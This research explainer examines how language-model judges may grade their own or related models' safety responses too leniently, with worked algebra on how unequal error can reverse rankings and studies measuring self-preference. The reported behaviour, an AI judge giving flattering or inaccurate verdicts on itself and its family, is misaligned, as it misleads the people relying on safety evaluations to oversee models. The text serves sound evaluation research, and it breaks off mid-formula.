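# Self-preference and family bias when language models grade the safety of other models

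## What does it mean for a model judge to favour its own family?

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer prompts with text that can be dangerous. Researchers and testing firms compare models' safety by giving each the same risky requests and reporting how often it does something harmful. For example, Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 1.4% chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

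In much published research, a language model decides whether each response was harmful. This model is called the judge, and the model whose responses it grades is called the rated model. Judges make mistakes, as human graders do. For example, a judge may grade its own responses, or those of closely related models, more leniently than they deserve. This matters especially when comparing models from different developers, since the choice of judge can then make one developer's models look safer than another's.

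### From one prompt to a harm rate

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how the grading works with a case in which a tester asks a model to write fake news. The model replies with an obviously joking headline about a Tesla that runs on pizza, and notes that the story is false.

The crudest grader is a program that searches the reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". It finds none here, so it records a successful attack. A safety classifier, a model trained only to sort text into harmful and harmless, may or may not flag the reply, depending on whether its categories include misinformation. A human reader may decide that the joke could not plausibly hurt anyone.

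A model judge receives the reply inside a written instruction, and the wording of that instruction matters a good deal. Wan and colleagues tested four instructions from earlier studies on the same judge, GPT-4o. The shortest has the judge rate harmfulness from 1 to 5 and leaves out the request that prompted the reply. Another has it answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the reply is an instance of the requested behaviour, and adds rules, such as that the instance must be unambiguous and the text itself must be harmful. When Llama 3, a model from Meta, answered a genuine request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, the judge with these rules treated it as parody. Two safety classifiers flagged the same story for violence.

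The tester divides the number of harmful verdicts by the number of responses to get a harm rate, called an attack success rate in studies of deliberate attacks. Wan and colleagues had 520 responses to one type of attack from each of Llama 2 and Llama 3, so changing one verdict would change a model's rate by about 0.2 percentage points. The first author, labelling by hand, found 22 successful attacks on Llama 2 (4.2%) and 26 on Llama 3 (5.0%), a difference of four responses.

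With margins that thin, the choice of grader can decide which model looks safer. The HarmBench safety classifier flagged 4.4% of Llama 2's responses and 1.9% of Llama 3's, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7% of the same responses. Only the second gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a study that used just one of these tools could have reached the opposite conclusion from a study that used the other. This disagreement need not reflect family bias, since OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, and the HarmBench classifier missed fake news and fake reviews that Llama 3 had written.

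### Three grading formats

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three ways of getting an assessment from a model judge.

In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. Many judges tend to pick whichever response comes first, so careful researchers run each comparison twice with the order swapped. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of models, and twelve models make 66 pairs.

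In direct scoring, the judge sees one response and rates it on a numerical scale. This takes less computation, but two judges can use the same scale differently, and the researcher must often choose a cutoff above which a response counts as harmful. The cutoff can affect the result as much as the choice of judge. Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted every rating of 3 or more on a five-point scale, but 1.3% when they counted only the maximum rating, as some papers do.

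In the last format, the judge gets one response and a list of written criteria, often called a rubric, and decides whether the response meets each criterion. A criterion can be as simple as "the sentence is all in lowercase".

Safety researchers mostly grade responses one at a time. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacks against language models. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate and 21 a harm score, and the review lists no pairwise win rate among its metrics. Model judges did at least some grading in 35 of the papers, alongside classifiers, searches for refusal phrases and human annotators. The usual safety verdict is therefore something like a rubric with a single item, "Is this response harmful?", which the judge's instructions may or may not spell out.

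The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) is typical. It tested 31 models from 11 providers. Three judges labelled each response SAFE or UNSAFE, and the majority decided. The judges came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which all had models among the 31.

Scores are common too. ODCV-Bench, a safety ranking of twelve models from several developers by Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, uses a scale from 0 to 5 and counts 3 or more as misconduct. The StrongREJECT grader combines a yes/no verdict with two ratings. Its judge decides whether the model refused (1) or complied (0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the harmful information is. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out, the researcher rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

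score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2.

A refusal scores 0 whatever else the response contains. A response that complies and gets a 4 for specificity and a 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.5.

Pombal and colleagues note that earlier studies of favouritism relied on pairwise comparisons and direct scores, often of general quality. The favouritism found in those studies may differ in size when a judge gives a yes/no verdict about harm.

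### Why models took over the grading

Human graders are slow and expensive, and an open-ended answer has no single correct form that a simple program could check. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the early systematic case for using a strong model as the grader instead. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions and gathered about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, mostly graduate students. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 agreed with the humans on 85% of comparisons of answers to the first part, while the humans agreed with one another on 81%.

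In the same paper, Zheng and colleagues gave the problem an early name, "self-enhancement bias", which they borrowed from social psychology. It means that a judge may favour answers it generated itself. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than the human graders did, and for Claude-v1 the figure was 25%. But GPT-3.5 showed no such tendency, and the judges also favoured some models other than themselves. The researchers concluded that they could not determine whether the bias existed. They had too little data, and a controlled experiment was hard to design because it is difficult to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

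Their study was about helpfulness and, as they acknowledged, largely left safety out. Safety researchers built their own graders. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the grader described above, compared automated scores with human ones on responses to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). It reported that StrongREJECT came closer to the human scores than any earlier automated grader it tested. This closeness on average is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are spread evenly across developers' models.

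### Severity, self-preference and family preference

A family is a group of models from one developer that share a lineage, such as the Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama or Qwen models. Judges also differ in severity, which is how strict or lenient they are towards all models, regardless of family. The safety organisation Apollo Research (2026) had models grade 2,904 records of AI coding sessions containing planted failures, such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to judge more severely, while Claude Sonnet and Opus gave more conservative scores.

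Self-preference means that a judge rates its own outputs higher than their quality warrants, relative to how it treats the outputs of others. Family preference is the same favour shown to other models in the judge's family. Both terms describe a pattern in the verdicts and do not imply a motive.

An invented example helps distinguish these. Suppose four models answer the same risky requests. A-large and A-small belong to one family, while B and C come from two other developers. The first row gives the harm rate according to reference labels, which are verdicts treated as correct, here from careful human graders. The other rows give the harm rates according to three of the models, each acting as a judge.

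| Who grades | A-large | A-small | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| B, a strict judge | 30% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| C, a lenient judge | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| A-large, which favours its family | 8% | 22% | 20% | 30% |

B overstates every model's harm rate by ten points, including its own, and C understates every rate by ten points. Both judges still rate A-large and B as equally harmful, as the reference labels do. A-large grades B and C perfectly, but it takes twelve points off its own harm rate, which is self-preference, and eight points off A-small's, which is family preference. Its verdicts therefore make A-large look less than half as harmful as B, when the two are equally harmful.

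C's verdict on itself shows how easily severity can pass for favouritism. C reports a 20% harm rate for its own outputs where the human graders found 30%, and anyone who saw only those two numbers might suspect self-preference. The rest of the row clears C, because every other model gets the same discount. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, criticise some earlier studies for exactly this confusion. In their own analysis they give each influence a separate term. Slightly simplified, the score that a judge gives an output is

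score = δ + β × (reference score) + γ (if the output is the judge's own) + λ (if it comes from a relative).

Here δ measures how severe or lenient the judge is in general, β measures how closely its scores follow the human scores, γ is self-preference, and λ is family preference. A judge can be lenient in general and also favour its own outputs. On a scale where higher means better, δ and γ are then both positive.

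Conversely, a judge can favour its own family even when it doesn't score that family highly. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare responses from all four. The judges compared general quality, not safety, and none saw text it had written itself, so the results could show only family preference. The Yi judge gave Yi responses 49.7% of the available support, which looks impartial because it is almost an even split. But the other three judges gave the same responses only 42.1% on average, because Yi's were the weakest in the group. The Qwen judge looks far more partisan, since it gave Qwen responses 62.0%, but these were the strongest responses and the other judges also gave them 54.4%. Both judges favoured their own families by about the same amount, 7.6 percentage points.

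### What counts as a relative

The definitions so far use names to decide whether models are related, which works well enough for two kinds of relation. A judge may grade outputs from the same model or from a sibling, as when Gemma 3 27B grades Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model in Google's Gemma series. Siblings usually share a basic design and much of their training data.

Training on another model's outputs can relate models from different developers. A company that wants a capable model cheaply can use distillation, which means having a stronger model write thousands of answers and training its own model to imitate them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) list this among the ways a judge can be related to the source of a rated model's training data. The title is their term for the inflated scores that may result. They group distillation with fine-tuning, in which developers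 train an existing model further, under the heading of inheritance.

A model can have ties to more than one family. Vicuna's developers, for example, trained Meta's LLaMA further on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. Vicuna's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) therefore derive from LLaMA, but much of its manner of answering comes from OpenAI's models. Sorting models by developer would class GPT-4 and Vicuna as unrelated. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 rated Vicuna far above the original LLaMA, at 6.39 against 2.61 out of 10 for the 13-billion-parameter versions. That alone is not a sign of bias, since human graders preferred Vicuna too.

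Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related to some degree, through distillation or similar training data, and they consider how to define and measure relatedness an open question. Few developers fully disclose what they trained on, so studies group models by family name. This is easy to check, but it can count a model closely related to the judge as "other". If the judge favours that model too, a comparison between "family" and "other" models will understate the judge's bias towards related models.

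## Why does error that differs between families matter more than error that is the same for all?

In the invented example above, a judge that was equally strict or lenient towards every model still ranked them correctly, but one that favoured its own family could rank them wrongly. When a judge compares two models, the difference between its errors on them matters more than the size of either error.

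### From two kinds of mistake to a wrong gap

A judge that gives yes/no verdicts can miss a harmful response or flag a harmless one. Let p be the true share of a model's responses that are harmful. Let m be the miss rate, the share of harmful responses that the judge passes as safe (1 minus its sensitivity), and let a be its false-positive rate. The reported harm rate adds the harmful responses that the judge catches to the harmless ones that it flags by mistake:

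reported rate = (1 − m)p + a(1 − p).

Subtracting the true rate p leaves the signed bias:

b = a(1 − p) − mp.

False alarms raise b and misses lower it. A positive b means the model looks more harmful than it is, and a negative b means it looks safer than it is.

For two models A and B, the judge reports p_A + b_A and p_B + b_B. The measured difference between them is therefore wrong by

b_A − b_B.

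*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) uses this identity to compare prompts, but it holds for any two groups of responses. For example, if a judge grades one model three points too leniently and the other accurately, the measured gap between them shifts by three points.

### What equal error does

A constant shift is the simplest case. If a judge adds ten points to both rates, b_A and b_B are both ten and cancel.

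The effect of equal error rates is less obvious, because b also depends on how often the model is harmful. Suppose A's true harm rate is 10% and B's is 20%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 on both. Among 1,000 responses from A, the judge catches 80 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flags 45 of the 900 harmless ones, so the measured harm rate is 12.5%. Among 1,000 from B, it catches 160 of 200 and wrongly flags 40 of 800, so the measured rate is 20%. The figure for B is correct only because the 40 misses cancel the 40 false alarms.

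The true gap of ten points has shrunk to 7.5. When a and m are the same for both models, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives

measured difference = (1 − m − a) × true difference.

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, which is sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, and it equals 0.75 here. As long as J is above zero, the gap shrinks but keeps its sign, apart from chance variation in the sample.

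Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by J for this reason. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 labelled samples, of which 8.3% were violations. The first caught 76% of the violations and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless samples. The second caught 57% and wrongly flagged 8%. The second judge has higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most samples were harmless and it wrongly flagged fewer of them. But its J is lower, 0.49 against 0.61, so it would shrink a true ten-point gap to 4.9 points, while the first judge would shrink it to 6.1.

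### An old problem in epidemiology

Epidemiologists met the same problem when they compared disease rates using imperfect diagnoses. In 1954 the statistician Irwin Bross asked how misclassification affects the conclusions researchers draw from standard significance tests. One of his examples was a large mental-health survey. Psychiatrists can rarely diagnose every respondent, so researchers sort people by their questionnaire answers and accept some mistakes in both directions. A model judge similarly substitutes for an expert who has no time to read everything.

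According to Lawrence and Taylor, Bross found that equally inaccurate measurement in two groups makes a real difference harder to detect, but doesn't make a false finding more likely when no difference exists. If accuracy differs between the groups, the result is biased.

In *Effects of Misclassification in Epidemiologic Studies* (1968), Gullen, Bearman and Johnson set out the shrinkage formula, which they credited to work from 1956, and suggested using it to compare disease rates in New York and Chicago. They were somewhat reassured that misclassification could hide a difference but not exaggerate one, and that it could not reverse one if both error rates were below 50%. These results depend on their explicit assumption that the error rates are the same in both cities.

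*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), a study of how judges compare AI agents, traces the distinction between equal and unequal error to Bross and to work by Copeland and colleagues from 1977. Epidemiologists call error "non-differential" when it is the same for every group, and such error pulls the measured difference between groups towards zero. Error that varies between groups is "differential" and can push the measured difference in either direction.

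### How unequal error reverses the order

Now suppose the judge in the worked example belongs to B's family. It grades A as before, but on B its sensitivity is only 0.40 and its false-positive rate is 0.02. The table shows the results for 1,000 responses from each model.

| | A | B, judge treats both alike | B, judge favours its family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 80 | 160 | 80 |
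| Harmless responses flagged | 45 | 40 | 16 |
| Reported harm rate | 12.5% | 20.0% | 9.6% |
| Signed bias, in points | +2.5 | 0 | −10.4 |

B produces twice as many harmful responses as A, but it now looks safer. The judge catches 80 harmful responses from each model and raises fewer false alarms on B, so it flags fewer of B's responses in total.

Li's version of the algebra shows that a reversal like this happens only if the unequal part of the error works against the true gap and is larger than what remains of that gap after the shared error shrinks it. Here, if the judge had the same error rates on B as on A, the ten-point gap would shrink to 7.5 points. The judge's extra leniency towards B takes off a further 10.4 points, leaving B 2.9 points below A.

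This makes a ranking easiest to reverse when the two models' true harm rates are close. If A's true harm rate were 18% instead of 10%, any sensitivity on B below 72.5% would put B ahead, even if the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same for both models.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, gives an example with an even smaller difference. A company changes its customer-support assistant, and the share of good replies rises from 63% to 65%. The judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies and 95% of its bad ones. If it recognises only 87% of the new version's good replies, and still 95% of the bad ones, the measured share of good replies falls by 0.25 points. Schultzberg names self-preference as one documented cause of such differences.

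The effect of a difference between families also depends on the kind of error. In the worked reversal, the judge's lower sensitivity on B accounts for 8 of the 10.4 points, and its lower false-positive rate for the other 2.4. False positives matter more at lower harm rates, because the identity multiplies the miss rate by p and the false-positive rate by 1 − p. If 5% of a model's responses are harmful, one extra point on the false-positive rate raises the reported harm rate by 0.95 points, while one extra point on the miss rate lowers it by 0.05. A judge that flags harmless text from its own family slightly less often could therefore distort a comparison between two fairly safe models more than a judge that misses many of its family's harmful responses. The epidemiological paper *The Effects of Misclassification on the Bias* reached a similar conclusion about medical screening, where the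 difference between two groups' false-positive rates caused much of the bias.

### Why more prompts make it worse

Running more prompts to check a surprising result reduces chance variation, which a standard error measures, but it does not change the difference in bias, b_A − b_B.

With 1,000 separate prompts for each model, the wrong-way gap of 2.9 points is about 2 standard errors wide, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 10,000 prompts for each, the gap is still 2.9 points but about 6.5 standard errors wide. A tester who looked only at the error bars would be almost certain that B was safer. More data doesn't fix this because systematic error would remain even in an infinitely large study, as the European Food Safety Authority points out in its *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*.

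### Why a good overall score is little protection

Researchers usually defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with reference labels. The judge in the worked reversal would pass many such checks. It grades 93.5% of A's responses and 86.4% of B's correctly, or about 90% overall. The even-handed judge scores about 93%, so an error big enough to reverse the ranking lowers accuracy by less than three points. A judge that called every response safe would score 85%, because 85% of the responses are harmless.

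Crayton looked for this problem in a real set of responses. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and two Qwen models, answered 180 questions about invented cities, films and scientists. Each question appeared in six prompt conditions. One used a neutral follow-up that asked the model to reconsider, while others pressed it to answer with confidence. An automatic scorer labelled whether each response made an unsupported claim about the invented thing, using fixed rules and sending unclear cases to a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another model, Mistral Large 3, supplied the reference labels.

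Crayton first checked a balanced sample of 288 responses, 48 from each condition. The scorer agreed with the reference labels on 92.4% of them. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged responses that were flagged correctly, was 0.916 out of 1. But the false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% in one condition to 33.3% in another, and the signed bias ranged from −4.2 to +14.6 points. These rates come from few responses (the 33.3% is 7 out of 21), and a statistical test did not rule out equal underlying false-positive rates.

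The second check tested the comparisons directly. Crayton took 300 pairings of a model with a question and had the reference model label the responses to four follow-up prompts, not all from the original six. One comparison was between a prompt that expressed confidence in the model's knowledge and the neutral request to reconsider. The confident prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the automatic scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. The 95% interval for the latter ran from −3.2 to 7.8, so there may have been no effect. The scorer had overstated the difference by 7 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 12.8.

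Two other comparisons held up better, and none of the comparisons changed direction. One fell from 11.3 to 7 points, and the other barely moved, from −16.3 to −16.7.

This is good evidence that a comparison can be badly distorted even when the overall score is high. But Crayton compared prompt conditions, not model families, so the figures do not measure how much a judge's error differs between families. The reference raters were also models, and no human labelled the responses. A second rater, MiniMax M3, disagreed with Mistral on only 4.75% of the 1,200 labels in the second check, but two models can make the same mistakes.

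### A reversal between two real models

Li found that a judge reversed the ranking of two models from different developers, though the test measured customer service, not safety. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet handled requests in simulated airline and retail settings, and a program checked the final state of the database to decide whether each had succeeded. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 9 points lower than Claude's, but the judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, rated GPT-4o 17.8 points higher, with a 95% interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

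GPT-6 Sol had a J of 0.11 on these tasks. With equal error rates across families, it would have shrunk the nine-point gap to about one point, which a small difference in error rates could have reversed. The other three judges picked the right winner but put the gap at 11.3 to 21.1 points. Equal error rates shrink gaps, so they do not readily explain these overestimates either.

A reversed ranking does not by itself show favouritism, because the algebra is the same whatever causes the error. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-4o both come from OpenAI, so family preference is a plausible explanation, but GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI judge, leaned towards Claude. Li also found that GPT-6 Sol often rejected Claude's successful conversations for breaking a procedural rule that the database check ignored.

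In Li's data, unequal error more often made judges overconfident than led them to confidently reverse a real difference. In a separate test, three judges each compared 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents, and Li detected unequal error in 32 of the 60 comparisons. The judges put the two versions in the wrong order in 11, but none of these was a statistically significant reversal of a real difference. A simulated judge whose errors did not depend on the version got the order wrong about as often, because many versions were nearly tied. In eight comparisons, a judge declared a clear improvement that the software tests could not confirm.

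### Where uniform error still does damage

Uniform error is tolerable only for deciding which model is safer. It can make a claim about a single model wrong, such as "fewer than 1% of its responses are harmful". A judge with a false-positive rate of 5% would flag 5% of the responses from a model that never produced anything harmful. A judge that raised no false alarms but caught only a fifth of harmful responses would flag 0.8% of the responses from a model whose true rate was 4%, so the model would appear to meet the 1% standard.

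Both problems occur in practice. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of peer-review comments were similar, and wrongly marked 3.2% of the dissimilar pairs in a labelled set as similar. The researchers therefore treated any reported rate below 3.2% as zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23. Statistical corrections can repair some reported rates, but *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction to two models can reverse their order.

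A judge that is equally strict with every model can also affect their scores unequally when its scale has a top and a bottom. Suppose that every response from one model deserves a 3 out of 5 for harmfulness, while half of another model's responses deserve a 5 and half a 2. The second model is more harmful on average, at 3.5 against 3. A strict judge that adds two points to every score, up to the maximum of 5, gives the first model 5 throughout. The second model's 5s stay at 5 and its 2s become 4s, so it averages 4.5 and looks safer than the first.

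A cutoff can have the same effect. ODCV-Bench, the safety ranking described earlier, counts a score of 3 or more as misconduct. Two models might each misbehave in 20% of trials, with the first model's misconduct always deserving a 3 and the second's always a 5. A judge that is one point too lenient towards every model would then report a misconduct rate of 0% for the first and 20% for the second.

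## How can undeserved favour be told apart from better answers?

A judge that gives its own family better safety ratings may be right. If one developer's models refuse dangerous requests more reliably than competitors' models do, an accurate judge from that family will report a lower harm rate for them. The raw gap between a judge's ratings of its own family and of other models therefore reflects both the quality of the answers and any undeserved favour.

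*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference from harmful self-preference. A judge's preference for its own solution is legitimate if that solution is correct and the rival's is wrong, and harmful if its own solution is wrong. The researchers found that harmful self-preference persisted, particularly on items the judge itself had got wrong.

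Most safety verdicts have no answer key, so researchers have tried to account for answer quality by comparing judges with other graders, adjusting for human scores, replacing the judge's answers with another model's, and replacing the judge itself.

### Comparing a judge with a reference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, worked with pairwise comparisons between a judge's answer and a rival's. Let δ be the true difference in quality between the two answers, and b the extra credit that the judge gives its own. A neutral grader picks the judge's answer with probability σ(δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The judge picks it with probability σ(δ + b). Their measure, the DBG score, is the average difference over all prompts:

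DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

The researchers take the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer and subtract the share in which the reference graders pick that answer. The reference graders were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which decided by combined vote. The judges in the main tests came from other series (Llama, Qwen and Gemma). The prompts came from sets covering general instructions, truthfulness and German-to-English translation, with 500 from each.

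Subtracting the reference graders' score can change the conclusion. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct awarded itself 52.3% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the reference graders gave it 54.5%, so Qwen had rated itself about two points too low. Comparing Qwen's score only with the 50.0% that Llama gave it would have suggested mild favouritism, probably by Qwen.

Small judges had far higher DBG scores than large ones. Chen and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models of different sizes with the same Llama rival. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.1. The researchers concluded that larger models make fairer judges.

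DBG scores are only as accurate as the reference graders' judgments. On 100 prompts, human annotators preferred Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to the 8-billion-parameter version 63% of the time, and the reference graders did so 66% of the time. Annotators and graders agreed on only 74% of individual prompts, so the overall rates were close largely because disagreements cancelled out. The three-point gap is larger than the DBG scores of several large judges.

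The S-shaped function also makes scores from different pairings hard to compare. If the two answers are equally good, a bias of b = 0.5 raises the judge's preference for its own answer from 50% to 62%. If the judge's answer is much better (δ = 3), the same bias raises that preference only from 95% to 97%. A strong judge paired with a weak rival can look almost unbiased because its preference for its own answer is already close to 100%.

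Undeserved favour was also harder to measure in commercial models. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred its own answer in 96.6% of the comparisons it decided consistently, compared with 88.0% for the reference graders. But more than 45% of its verdicts changed when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. The researchers excluded those comparisons, and the remaining ones may have been easier to judge.

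Poor judgement can also raise a DBG score without any favouritism. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers in half of all comparisons. If those answers deserved to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score would be 42 points.

### Adjusting for human scores

A judge and a human may use the same scale differently, so subtracting a reference score from the judge's absolute score is not enough to isolate self-preference. The regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, described earlier, allows for this by separately estimating the judge's severity, its agreement with human scores and its self-preference.

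They illustrate this with a simulated judge whose scores rise by 0.8 for each point on the human scale, with 0.25 added when it scores its own answers. If humans score two answers at 0.5, the judge gives 0.4 to the other model's answer and 0.65 to its own. The extra 0.25 is the same whether the judge's answers are generally better or worse than other models' answers, although the raw averages would be very different.

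Nine Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral models answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers on six criteria, including completeness, logical correctness and faithfulness to the source material. Three trained human raters scored each answer on the same criteria, and the average of their scores served as the reference.

GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers more highly than the human scores justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

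These effects were small in absolute terms. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe the self-preference as comparable to a difference of 0.02 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. When every model scores that highly, a difference of 0.02 can change their order.

The bias also depended on what the judge was grading. GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured themselves most on logical correctness, while Llama 3 8B was harshest towards itself on faithfulness. A coefficient measured on one criterion may therefore be a poor guide to bias on another, including harm. The researchers left potentially harmful requests out of their prompts, but they found self-preference by GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 in an older dataset that included harmlessness among its five criteria.

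This method depends on accurate human scores, because noise in them can look like self-preference. Suppose an unbiased judge scores every answer at its true quality, and its own answers are 0.10 better on average. If half of the variation in human scores among one model's answers is noise, the regression will estimate that the judge's scores rise by only about 0.5 for each point on the human scale. It will then adjust for only half of the real difference, and the other 0.05 will appear as self-preference. If the judge's own answers are worse than average, the same error will make it look harsh towards itself.

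That resembles part of the pattern in the results, since Llama 3 8B was among the weakest models. The human scores were also noisy. Agreement between the three raters averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time because most scores were high.

But noise probably doesn't explain everything. When the researchers removed the weakest models' answers, the estimates shrank slightly, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed statistically significant. Controlling for answer length barely changed them. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the human scores with ratings from a model family excluded from the rest of the analysis.

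### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, take up the problem of the coin-tossing judge. They split the gap between judge and reference into two kinds of mistake. Let w be the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. Let u be the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and v the same probability when it is better. Then

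bias = (1 − w) × u − w × (1 − v).

The first term is the share of comparisons that the judge's answers win but don't deserve to, and the second is the share they deserve to win but lose. For the judge that picks by coin toss and whose answers deserve to win 8% of the time, u and v are both 0.5, and the formula gives 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42.

Some earlier studies measured harmful self-preference by u, the rate at which a judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse. But a model often grades badly on the questions it answers badly, so u can be high even if the judge would be just as likely to misgrade another model's answer.

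Roytburg and colleagues therefore add a control. They take a question on which the judge's answer lost to a rival's according to the reference, and find another model whose answer lost to the same rival. They put that answer in place of the judge's and ask the judge to choose again. The measure is the difference between the two results:

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks the other model's worse answer).

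The question and the rival stay the same, so the question's difficulty should largely cancel out. The researchers applied this control to four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. In competition mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B picked its own wrong solutions with a probability of 30.6%, but it was 5.1 points more likely to pick other models' wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own with a probability of 54.1%, 20 points higher than for other models' wrong ones, though that result comes from only 20 problems.

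The control reverses the conclusion about size. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers Chen and colleagues released, so the two measures can be compared for the same Qwen2.5 judges, Llama rival and set of general instructions.

| Qwen2.5 judge | DBG score | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 41.7 points | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
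| 14 billion | 2.1 points | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 2.6 points | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge chose almost at random, regardless of whose answer it was looking at. The two larger judges made fewer mistakes, but those mistakes tended to favour their own answers. They still had low DBG scores because they also failed to recognise some of their own better answers, and the two kinds of mistake largely cancelled out. A tester who picked one of the larger judges for its low DBG score would have got a judge that gave its own worse answers about ten points of undeserved support.

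*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is best known for finding that uncertainty explains about 90% of measured self-preference, but descriptions of this figure vary. In the body of the paper, the researchers write that uncertainty accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference on average, and they conclude that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The abstract could give the impression that the findings that stay significant cover 89.6% of the total. According to the conference's plain-language summary, the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

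The wording in the body fits the data best. The detailed results cover 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. Leaving out four that concern news summaries, the excess is on average 89.6% smaller than the raw rate. The excess stayed statistically significant in 28 of the 54 combinations, which matches the abstract's statement that about half of the earlier results hold up, so the average reduction does not mean that nine in ten findings were false.

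The 89.6% figure also doesn't mean that the remaining bias is negligible. Some judges were harder on their own wrong answers than on others', so their scores fell by more than 100% and offset smaller reductions elsewhere. On general instructions, Gemma 2 9B kept 22.9 of the 43.5 points in its raw score. The raw rate also includes guesswork. If a judge picked its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' 40% of the time, guesswork would account for 80% of its self-preference, but the remaining ten-point favour could still reorder a close ranking. Across the 50 combinations behind the figure, this favour averaged about 5 points.

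The four combinations on news summaries came from a reproduction of influential work by Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than they gave other models' inferior summaries, so the control removed the original effect in these cases.

The design's main weakness is that two answers can both lose to a rival without being equally bad. The researchers tried using only control answers that made the same error as the judge's, or only models with similar overall accuracy. The results were consistent but less precise. For open-ended tasks, they also relied on other models to decide which answers were worse.

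A safety version of this test could compare how often a judge passes its own harmful responses with how often it passes other models' harmful responses to the same requests. It would also need to include harmless responses, because false alarms matter most when the models are fairly safe.

### Keeping the answers and changing the judge

The control by Roytburg and colleagues keeps the judge the same and changes the answer, whereas Awuni and colleagues, in their study of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, compared how judges from different families treated the same answers. Four judges compared each of the six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

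Each comparison divides one unit of support between two answers, so every judge gives the four families an average of 50%. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge j gives family c as

support(j, c) = 50% + strength(c) + affinity(j, c),

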